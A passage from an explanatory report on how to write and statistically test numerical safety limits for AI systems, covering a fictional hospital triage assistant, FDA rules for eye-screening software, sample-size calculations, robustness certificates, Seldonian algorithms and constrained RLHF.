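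| Lower 97.5% bound above 85% | About 179 | Fails | Under 0.1% | About 2% |

When a rule sets a limit on the observed rate, a system whose true rate is exactly at that limit has about a 50% chance of passing. A larger trial also counts no more than a smaller one, since 17 of 20 and 1,700 of 2,000 are both 85%. A limit on the confidence bound shows patients which levels of performance the test has ruled out.

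A floor of 75% may still have been reasonable. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors examining patients directly achieved average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same kind of standard, and they note that fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. But patients had no visible part in choosing the floor. According to FDA's summary, the application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, such as results from a preference study.

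### The patients who dropped out of the count

Of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures, 73 do not appear in the main result. The reading center had not graded 40 of them, so nobody knew whether they had the disease. As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the system was wrong about all 40, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%.

The reported 95% interval for sensitivity is 76.7% to 84.2%, which is above the tested 75% but entirely below the published 85%. Even this interval may be too favorable. A sensitivity of 80.7% implies that the system found 173 of about 214 cases, and a standard calculation for those counts gives an interval of about 75% to 86%, so the system might barely have passed.

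For the other 33 patients, IDx-DR reported that the photographs were not good enough, and ten of these patients had the disease. Sensitivity would be 83.2% if those ten were counted as misses and 88.0% if they were counted as detected. Counting them as detected is defensible because FDA's summary tells clinicians to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist, but the right choice depends on whether clinics do this. The hospital's counting rule avoids this dispute by treating a missing answer as "can wait".

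### A rule without numbers

After the trial, FDA created a class II category for this kind of software. The current special controls, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, require companies to measure sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and of negative results that are correct. Companies must report a confidence interval for each measure and must not treat several images from one patient as independent without justification. They must also study how results vary with the camera and the person using it. The controls set no minimum for any of these measures, so a company could meet every testing requirement and still have a poor product.

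FDA can reject such a product when it compares it with one already on the market. Innolitics describes this comparison for a later version of IDx-DR, which its maker tested against the original on data from the original trial, but doesn't give a numerical threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most of the approximately 1,450 AI devices reached the market through this kind of comparison, known as substantial equivalence.

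Comparing a new device with an earlier one gives reviewers flexibility, which is useful when the new device is slightly worse at one task and much better at another. It also means patients cannot look up the lowest performance FDA would accept. If reviewers allowed each new product to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall by ten points over five products without anyone deciding to allow a drop that large.

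Eye-screening algorithms vary widely in sensitivity. According to Retinal Physician, a comparison of seven algorithms on images from US veterans found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. England's screening program requires its human graders to exceed 85%. When researchers tested eight systems on that program's images, sensitivities ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, so at least one fell short of the standard for human graders.

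### What FDA proposes for generative AI

Generative AI, which writes free text, is harder to fit into a rule like the one for glucose monitors. MedTech Dive reports that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper that suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, using benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington (2026) reads it as a sign that FDA does not plan a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

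FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices does not set pass marks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that companies would set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and that the people who judge the answers should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Where a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". FDA also asks the public how large the samples should be.

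Some of its ideas would already improve the hospital's limit. FDA wants companies to test the finished product as patients will use it, not the underlying model alone. It also treats escalating too often as a failure, so a device couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. The hospital's task is easier than FDA's in one respect. Patients can write anything to the assistant, but it gives only two answers, "urgent" and "can wait", so a tester can count how often each is wrong.

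### A clause for the hospital

The fictional hospital could combine the best features of these rules, with a separate limit for the most dangerous misses:

> 1. This limit applies to the version and settings of the assistant that the hospital will use. The hospital's counting rule defines "urgent" and "miss".
> 2. The upper one-sided 95% confidence bound on the share of urgent messages that the assistant misses must be no higher than 2%. The assistant must meet this limit separately for patients over 65 and for all other patients.
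> 3. For messages where at least two of the three physicians judge that a person needs emergency care at once, the same bound must be no higher than 1%.
> 4. The same bound on the share of non-urgent messages that the assistant flags as urgent must be no higher than 15%.
> 5. The assistant must miss none of the 50 messages in the nurses' stress test.
> 6. An independent tester draws the other messages at random from all messages that patients sent in the previous three months. The vendor does not see any test messages beforehand.
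> 7. Every message drawn counts. A message that the physicians have not labeled counts as an error, whatever the assistant answered. If the assistant gives no answer within ten minutes, its answer counts as "can wait".
> 8. The tester fixes the number of messages in advance and adjusts the calculation for patients who sent more than one.
> 9. If the assistant fails any part of this test, the hospital does not switch it on, and nurses keep reading every message. The vendor may try again only with a changed assistant and newly drawn messages.

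Another organization could reuse the clause by replacing the event, the groups and the numbers. Line 5 is an outright ban that applies only to a fixed list of messages, so the result is clear and doesn't depend on how much data the tester collects. Line 8 matters because errors often cluster in the same people. In the Libre 3 study, the lower bound for low readings was about two percentage points below the observed share, roughly twice the gap that 3,667 independent readings would give.

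Adding lines makes a good assistant more likely to fail one by bad luck, and lines 2 to 4 each need enough messages of their own. A bad assistant does not become more likely to pass, since it has to pass every line.

Some common phrases would undo this work:

| Phrase | Why a tester cannot apply it | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinically acceptable accuracy" | The line between pass and fail exists only once someone decides it | A number and the confidence bound it applies to |
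| "Sensitivity above 85%" | It could refer to the observed share, the bound or a planning goal | "The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on sensitivity must exceed 85%" |
| "An error rate of at most 2%" | It does not name the denominator | "At most 2% of urgent messages" |
| "Similar performance in children" | It does not state how large a difference is allowed | A separate limit for children |
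| "As accurate as a doctor" | Eye doctors' average sensitivity was 33% in one study and 73% in another | The doctors to compare with, the same cases for both, and the largest gap allowed |
| "No worse than the previous version" | It sets no margin, and the standard can slip with each version | A fixed minimum that every version must meet |
| "Never misses an emergency" | No finite test can show a rate of zero | A maximum rate, or a fixed list of cases that the system must get right |
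| "Among cases that could be analyzed" | The hardest cases can drop out of the count | A rule for every missing label and missing answer |

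## How many tests a limit needs

The hospital's clause requires the tester to set the number of messages in advance but does not specify the number. If the test is too small, a good assistant will probably fail it, and patients will go without a tool that meets their own limit.

### When no misses are allowed

The smallest possible test allows no misses at all. Suppose an assistant misses a share r of urgent messages. It handles one message correctly with probability 1 − r, and n messages in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. At a 95% confidence level, an assistant whose miss rate is at the maximum may pass at most 5% of the time, so the tester needs an n for which

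(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, which is the same as n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

For the 2% limit, n is 149. When r is small, n is roughly 3/r, or 150 here, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r. At the hospital's base rate of 8%, the tester has to draw about 1,860 messages to find 149 urgent ones. If only 5% of messages were urgent, the tester would need about 3,000.

Doctors use the shortcut in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that after n operations without a certain complication, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%. This figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that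 the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

A zero-failure test is only useful if zero is a realistic result. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the researchers expected some of these patients to have liver problems regardless of the painkiller, so they added a control group.

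Many safety tests of AI models are too small to reliably detect harmful answers at the rates people care about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts meant to get harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such prompts would have a 59% chance of completing the whole set without giving any.

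### A fair chance for a good assistant

An assistant that misses 1% of urgent messages is twice as good as the limit requires. Its chance of handling 149 of them without a miss is 0.99^149, or about 22%. Statisticians call the chance that a good enough system passes the power of the test. The tester can increase it by drawing more messages and allowing a few misses:

| Urgent messages tested | Misses allowed | All messages to label | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
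|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | About 1,860 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 500 | 4 | 6,250 | 3% | 44% | 89% |
| 969 | 12 | About 12,100 | 5% | 82% | Over 99% |

The last row shows the smallest test that gives the 1% assistant at least an 80% chance of passing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests similarly. It assumes that the true failure rate is about half the permitted rate, and it fixes in advance the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a system.

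A fair test is expensive. Three physicians have to label each of the 12,100 messages, and at a minute per message that takes about 600 hours. The cost rises in proportion as the limit gets stricter:

| Maximum rate | Cases needed if no failures are allowed | Cases needed for about 80% power | Failures then allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 361 | 11 |
| 2% | 149 | 969 | 12 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,941 | 12 |
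| 0.5% | 598 | 3,885 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 19,400 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 194,400 | 12 |

All these figures assume a 95% confidence level, and the third column assumes a system whose true rate is half the maximum. A system closer to the limit needs a much larger test. If the assistant's true rate were 1.5%, the tester would need about 4,300 urgent messages to give it an 80% chance of passing, more than the 4,000 the hospital receives in a year.

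Comparing two systems also takes more data than checking one against a fixed number. Kaur calculates that 299 harmless answers are enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect that a new model has halved an old model's 1% rate. A limit such as "half as many errors as the previous version" may therefore require far more tests to enforce than a fixed maximum.

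### What makes the test larger

The clause sets separate limits for patients over 65 and for everyone else, and each limit needs its own sample. The tester may draw from three months of messages, which contain about 1,000 urgent ones, half from each group. With 500 messages and four permitted misses per group, an assistant that misses 1% in both groups has a 44% chance of passing each test and only a 19% chance of passing both. If the hospital used six months of messages, the chance of passing both would rise to about 67%.

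The clause's 1% limit for people who need emergency care at once has a worse problem. If one urgent message in four is of this kind, three months would supply about 250 of them. Even a test that allows no failures requires 299, so even a perfect assistant could not pass. The hospital could collect messages for longer, add messages from similar hospitals or accept a looser limit. It should calculate this before promising the limit to patients.

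A good assistant with an 82% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 45% chance of passing them all. Raising that to about 80% requires about a 95% chance of passing each test, which for a 2% limit takes about 1,570 urgent messages instead of 969.

The tester does not have to raise the confidence level when checking several limits, because a bad assistant has to pass the test for every limit. Statisticians often divide the permitted 5% among several tests when passing any one of them is enough. Without that correction, a vendor that submitted ten versions, each just over the limit, could have up to a 40% chance of getting one approved.

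A tester who stops as soon as the results look good creates the same problem. Suppose the tester checks after 149, 500 and 969 urgent messages and passes the assistant if it meets the standard at any of these points. An assistant with a true rate of 2% would then pass about 10% of the time instead of 5%. The clause therefore fixes the number of test messages in advance.

The tester also needs more messages when some patients send several, because related cases carry less information than their number suggests. A common correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect,

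design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the hospital's patients send 1.6 urgent messages each on average and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1.3, and the tester needs about 1,260 urgent messages instead of 969. The tester could instead pick one message per patient, but patients who write often would then count for less than the limit intends.

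The effect is larger for test sets in which writers produce many variations of one prompt. In Kaur's example, clusters of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Kaur recommends modeling the clusters directly when they matter, since the formula is only an approximation. The same paper shows how a report can omit the information a reader needs to do this. Anthropic tested its older model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is what users experience.

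Running more tests does not make up for testing the wrong cases. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety test sets resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' requests. Finding no failures on such prompts does not set an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Failures that nobody has named

A limit covers only the event it defines, so a system can meet it and still fail in ways nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to bound this risk, based on an idea from the study of animal species. If a biologist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more to discover. The classic estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number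 of animals seen.

Suppose the assistant misses 12 of 969 urgent messages, and five of these misses are each the only one of their kind, such as a message in slang or one that shows a symptom only in a photo. The estimated chance that a future urgent message leads to a kind of miss not yet seen in testing is then 5/969, or about 0.5%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. On records of AI coding agents at work, their bound was tighter than those from simpler methods.

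The result depends on how someone decides which failures are of the same kind. If the hospital treats every misread symptom as one kind, it will soon run out of new kinds to find. Patients and nurses could help decide, for example by saying which misses the same fix could prevent.

### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

The numbers so far come from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible count of misses. Some testers use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It states that the chance of observing a rate at least ε below the true one is at most

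e^(−2nε²).

If an assistant misses 2% of urgent messages but the tester sees no misses, the observed rate is 0.02 too low. To keep the chance of this below 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires n ≥ ln 20 / (2 × 0.02²), or 3,745 urgent messages. The exact calculation requires 149.

Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger sample size because it applies to any measurement with a fixed range, including scores between 0 and 1. It doesn't account for how little the number of misses varies between samples when misses are rare. The gap widens as limits get stricter, since halving the maximum rate doubles the exact sample size but quadruples Hoeffding's. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that a margin of one in a million at 99.9% confidence would take about 3.8 trillion simulations.

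*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares methods for estimating probabilities from samples and advises against using Hoeffding's inequality for yes-or-no outcomes. It found that for rates close to 0 or 1, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, was narrower than the intervals from the other methods tested.

The choice of statistical method can decide whether a system passes. If the assistant missed none of 969 urgent messages, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate would be about 0.3% by the exact binomial method and 3.9% by Hoeffding's inequality, so it would meet the 2% limit only by the exact method. The hospital should name that method in its clause, along with the adjustment for patients who write more than once.

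### A certificate for one failure in a billion

The certificate that Levy and Perl propose applies to much stricter limits. Besides the maximum rate, the public authority fixes the range of conditions the system must cope with, such as how much glare may fall on a car's camera. The tester then uses RoMA, a method from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, and an extension from Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*. To check whether an emergency braking system recognizes pedestrians, the tester would:

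1. Take a photo of a pedestrian that the system classifies correctly, and make many randomly altered copies within the permitted range.
2. Record the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer for each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error.
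5. Repeat this for many photos, average the results and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

The system receives a certificate if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's maximum rate.

The fourth step makes very low rates seem measurable because it lets the tester calculate how often an error occurs without ever seeing one. On a bell curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion is about six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything in a sample of a few thousand. The result therefore depends on the scores still following the curve where the tester has no data. Suppose one altered photo in 10,000 makes the system react very differently. A tester who tries 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of seeing none of these, and the other scores may fit a bell curve perfectly. The calculation could then give a rate of one in a billion when the true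 rate is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

Sometimes the scores clearly don't follow the curve, which often happens when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. In one such comparison, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. When the scores don't fit, the tester can either count every possible variation, which takes far too long for large systems, or narrow the range of conditions until the scores fit and leave the rest uncertified. Narrowing the range lets the test method influence what the certificate covers, which the authority was supposed to decide.

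The certificate also differs from the hospital's miss rate because it covers only inputs that the system already classifies correctly. It measures how easily small changes to those inputs cause an error. Levy and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier that was 93.7% accurate on test images, and its robustness scores were between 99.52% and 99.91% in every category. A braking system could likewise get a high score while missing some pedestrians altogether.

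In their braking example, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and a confidence level of 99%. They point out that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality but do not give the result:

n ≥ ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to finish. The exact method requires 4.6 billion independent trials even if none of them fail. If each trial were an hour of driving, one car would have to drive nonstop for about 525,000 years. Altered copies of photos are much easier to produce, but thousands of copies of one street scene don't count as thousands of independent trials.

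In a published test of the method, Levy and colleagues used 100 images per category and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the limit in the braking example. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) reports that RoMA came within 1% of exact counts on networks small enough for exact counting. That result is reassuring for a limit of 5% or 10%, but it provides almost no information about a limit of one in a billion.

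Levy and Perl use the braking case as an illustration and leave the test of a real braking system to future work. They also admit that Hoeffding's inequality could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Butler and Finelli had already concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical testing of conventional life-critical software would take an impossible amount of work. The proposal's division of labor between authority and tester remains useful at rates like the hospital's, where a tester can count failures and doesn't need a bell curve.

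### Who has to prove what

All the sample sizes above assume that the vendor must prove the assistant safe. A hospital could instead use the assistant unless someone proves it unsafe, by showing with 95% confidence that it misses more than 2%. With 500 urgent messages, the two rules lead to different decisions over a wide range of results:

| Misses in 500 | If the vendor must prove it safe | If patients must prove it unsafe |
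|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The hospital uses it | The hospital uses it |
| 5 to 15 | The hospital does not use it | The hospital uses it |
| 16 or more | The hospital does not use it | The hospital does not use it |

When a test finds between 5 and 15 misses, neither the vendor nor the patients can prove their case, so the side without the burden of proof wins. If the vendor has the burden, an assistant that misses only 1% of urgent messages will probably stay out of use. If the patients have it, an assistant that misses 3% stays in use 57% of the time.

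A small test also benefits the side without the burden of proof. If patients had to prove the assistant unsafe with only 20 urgent messages, they would need to find at least three misses. An assistant that misses 5% of urgent messages would produce three or more misses only about 8% of the time, so its vendor would have no reason to pay for more data.

Putting the burden on the vendor also hurts patients when a good assistant fails the test, because they keep waiting three days for an answer. It favors large vendors too, which can more easily pay for 12,000 labeled messages. A hospital that wants smaller vendors to compete could pay for a shared test set and keep it secret.

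More data narrows the disputed zone but cannot always remove it. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) describes a program that checks rules such as "women must receive job offers at no less than 80% of the men's rate". The program draws simulated applicants until the sample shows whether the rule holds. It checked a fairness rule on an image-recognition network with about 16 million parameters in under 12 minutes, with a one in ten billion chance of error. But if the true ratio is exactly 80%, it may run forever. The hospital's tester can't simulate real patients' messages and will run out of data much sooner, so the clause has to state what happens when the result is unclear.

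Developers already carry the burden of proof when they have to write a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. How much evidence to require can depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before the test, the regulator considers it equally likely that the model's harm rate is 1% (unsafe) or 0.5% (safe). To justify release, the test must make the 1% rate 100 times less likely than the 0.5% rate, which takes 915 harmless answers in a row. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would take about 92,000.

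The number of tests needed also depends on the starting odds. If the vendor persuaded the regulator that the model was four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, 639 harmless answers would be enough. The regulator should therefore set the odds before the test and without relying on the vendor's word.

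## Training a system to meet limits that its users set

So far, the vendor has trained its assistant first and the tester has checked it afterward. If the assistant fails, physicians have spent hundreds of hours labeling messages and the hospital still has no assistant it can use. The vendor can make this less likely by building the limit into the training.

### Why a penalty is not enough

A standard learning algorithm searches a set of possible models for the one that scores highest on some objective, such as giving few wrong answers. To discourage a behavior, a developer usually subtracts a penalty for it from the score, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. The patients' exchange rate of 20 needless referrals per missed emergency works as a penalty of this kind, and the assistant that followed it missed 2.5% of urgent messages, although the patients wanted at most 2%.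 To find a penalty that produces 2%, someone has to try several and analyze the results, which most patients and nurses can't do.

Thomas and colleagues give this work to the designer of the algorithm. They named Seldonian algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer's full problem adds an objective to the formula for a single limit and allows any number of limits:

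choose a from A to maximize f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The data that the algorithm receives | Past messages with the physicians' labels |
| a | A learning algorithm | One way of training the assistant |
| A | All the algorithms that the designer considers | All the ways of training it that the vendor considers |
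| a(D) | What the algorithm returns | A trained assistant, or "no solution found" |
| f(a) | How useful the algorithm is | How few non-urgent messages its assistants flag |
| gᵢ | The user's measure of undesirable behavior number i, which is above zero if a model breaks the limit | The miss rate minus 0.02 |
| δᵢ | The largest allowed chance of returning a model that breaks limit i | 5% |
| n | The number of limits | 1, or 2 with a separate limit for each age group |

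The user doesn't need to know how any particular model scores on g. The algorithm has to estimate that from the data, and it can't do so with certainty, which is why the formula contains a δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the work, says that in general nobody can guarantee that a learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behavior.

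### Split, select, test

The Seldonian algorithm for predicting grades works in three steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts. Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
2. Use only the first part to select one candidate model. The candidate should score well on the objective, and it should also look likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use only the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

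Suppose the fictional hospital has 12,500 labeled messages, 1,000 of them urgent, and the vendor puts half in each part. The assistant gives each message a probability of being urgent, and the vendor has to choose the cutoff above which the assistant flags a message. Three cutoffs give these results on the first half:

| Cutoff | Misses in 500 urgent messages | Non-urgent messages flagged | Chance of passing step 3 if this is the true miss rate | Miss rate plus twice the margin of error |
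|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 (2%) | 4% | 3% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 4 (0.8%) | 6% | 63% | 2.8% |
| Low | 1 (0.2%) | 12% | Over 99% | 1.7% |

An algorithm that used only the observed miss rate would choose the high cutoff, because it flags the fewest messages and seems to meet the 2% limit. That cutoff would then almost certainly fail the test. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by doubling the margin of error when they select a candidate. Only the low cutoff's miss rate stays below 2% with the doubled margin added, so it becomes the candidate.

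In step 3, the vendor tests the low cutoff on the other 500 urgent messages. If the assistant misses 2 of them, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is about 1.25%. The bound on g is then 0.0125 − 0.02 = −0.0075, which is below zero, so the algorithm returns the assistant. If it misses 5, the bound on the miss rate is about 2.1%, which puts the bound on g above zero, so the algorithm returns "no solution found".

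The vendor needs separate data for the test because a search through many models will find some that look safe by luck. A vendor that submits many versions may get a bad one approved for the same reason.

"No solution found" counts as safe in this scheme, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy every limit. The designer therefore has to keep that answer rare, and the hospital needs a fallback, which in this case is for nurses to continue reading every message. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit uses that need a new decision rule where none exists yet.

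The choice of bound strongly affects how often the algorithm finds a solution. In an invented hiring problem, a version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed data on around 300,000 past applicants to return a model more than half the time, while a version that used Student's t-test needed around 10,000. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian". This approximation can be poor for rare events such as missed emergencies, so the exact binomial bound is a better choice for the hospital.

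### Grades and insulin

The 2019 experiments used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with average errors that differed by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions reduced this difference to between 0.01 and 0.03 points, within the limit of 0.05, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

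The same experiment shows how hard it is to choose a penalty weight. A weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. A user who had picked 0.1 would have had no warning that the gap would be so large. When Thomas and colleagues combined the weight of 0.1 with a safety test, the gap was 0.03.

This experiment provides little evidence about the 5% chance of failure, however, because the training sets were almost identical. The researchers trained the algorithms 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. A second experiment, in which the task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, tested the guarantee properly. The researchers ran 250 trials for each size of training set under each of five fairness definitions. The Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Two well-known methods for fair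 classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it more often under at least one definition.

That comparison puts the two rival methods at some disadvantage, because they were not designed for all five definitions of fairness. But even under the definitions they were designed for, both often returned unfair models when the training set was small. The Seldonian algorithms gave up some accuracy for reliability in some cases, and with small training sets they often returned no model.

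The limits in this experiment were also looser than many people would want. The tolerance for demographic parity was 15 percentage points, but the loan study participants who chose their own thresholds usually asked for single digits. Tightening the tolerance from 15 points to 3 takes about 25 times as much data, even for a model with no gap, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

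The third experiment concerned insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. Before each meal, a formula calculates the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

A doctor sets a range for the two personal factors, CF and CR, and the algorithm tries to narrow it. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. Under the user's limit, a new range must not make low blood sugar more common or severe than the doctor's range did, with δ set to 5%.

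A standard algorithm often broke this limit when it had little data, even though its objective already penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, which puts its true failure rate below about 1.5% for this simulated patient. It sometimes found a better range after one month of data and always did after five. There were only 27 possible ranges, so it tested all of them on the same data and divided the 5% among the tests instead of splitting the data.

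But the new ranges increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the user had not set a limit on it. The researchers then ran 32 trials with a limit on high blood sugar instead. The algorithm returned "no solution found" every time. They confirmed that this was correct, because each of the 27 ranges would have either broken the new limit or done worse on the main objective. The hospital's clause guards against the same problem by limiting needless flags as well as missed emergencies.

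### How far a non-expert could get

The designer also decides how users will state their limits. Besides the labeling of harmful outcomes, UMass' *Seldonian Algorithms* describes two other kinds of interface. Users can supply a formula that estimates g from data, or write an expression from ready-made terms, such as

g(θ) = abs(False_Positive_Male − False_Positive_Female) − 0.01

where θ (theta) is the model and "abs" makes the difference positive. This expression limits the gap between men's and women's false positive rates to one percentage point. The expression for the hospital's limit would be even shorter.

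A nurse could learn to read such an expression in a few minutes and could label outcomes without learning any notation. Patients and nurses are better qualified than a statistician to do this labeling. In the insulin experiment, a user could have scored each day −1 if something bad happened and 0 if not.

Other parts of setting limits would still be too hard for most users. The researchers' actual measure of low blood sugar penalized each minute by the square of the distance from the target, so someone had to decide that a drop twice as deep is four times as bad. Thomas and colleagues list similar questions for doctors, such as whether slightly more time with mildly low blood sugar is acceptable if high blood sugar becomes much rarer. Users also have to know what to do when the system returns "no solution found". The limits may contradict one another, or there may be too little data, and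 the two problems call for opposite responses. In 2019 the researchers listed how to explain the cause to users as an open problem.

The software that grew out of this research is mainly for people who can program. UMass describes its *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* as a tool for "researchers, data scientists, and beginners", but most of its features require programming in Python. Beginners can specify limits in a graphical interface, and UMass promises that future releases will let them train and evaluate a model there without programming.

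The 2019 experiments don't show whether non-experts could use any of these interfaces, because the researchers chose all the limits themselves. At the hospital, a data scientist could enter the expression, and the patients could check it against example messages before training starts.

### Language models with a learned harm score

A chatbot's answers are harder to constrain than a grade prediction, because no simple formula can distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores.

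An earlier method, Safe RLHF, learns to score responses separately for helpfulness and harm. It trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. Such constrained training usually uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that automatically rises while the chatbot is over the limit and falls while it is under. Nobody has to guess the right weight, but the method doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the limit on new questions.

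*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee to Safe RLHF by turning it into a Seldonian algorithm. During training, the algorithm requires the average harm score plus a safety margin to stay below the limit. The margin grows when scores vary more or samples are smaller. The finished chatbot then answers held-out questions, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average harm score. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

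They tried this on three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, the largest of which have about 3 billion parameters. The harm and helpfulness scores came from an existing dataset in which people had judged the two qualities separately. GPT-4 then compared the new method's Llama model with the Safe RLHF version on 100 new questions:

| GPT-4's judgment | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
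|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 46 | 25 | 29 |

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained the smallest model 30 times with δ at 10%, and none of the 30 resulting models broke the limit. The training sets were resamples of the same data, so the trials were not independent. If they had been, the result would put the failure rate below about 9.5%, just enough to support the claim. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show the test stopping an unsafe model.

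Another experiment tightened the limit from 0 to −12 in five steps. Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits and the new method met all five, although the experiment included only one trial of each.

All these results depend on the learned harm score, and the guarantee does not cover errors in it. If the score rates a dangerous answer as harmless, the safety test will also count it as harmless. The limit also applies to the average score, which can hide serious failures. Suppose 95 of 100 answers score −2 and the other five, all of them dangerous, score +20. The average is −0.9, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though 5% of its answers are dangerous.

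The zero has no fixed meaning either, because the score is learned only from comparisons between answers, and adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. To use the method, stakeholders would have to label a sample of answers themselves and find out what share of the answers scoring below the limit they consider harmful. They could then replace the average score with a count of harmful answers and set a maximum rate, as the hospital does.

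### A guarantee on the average

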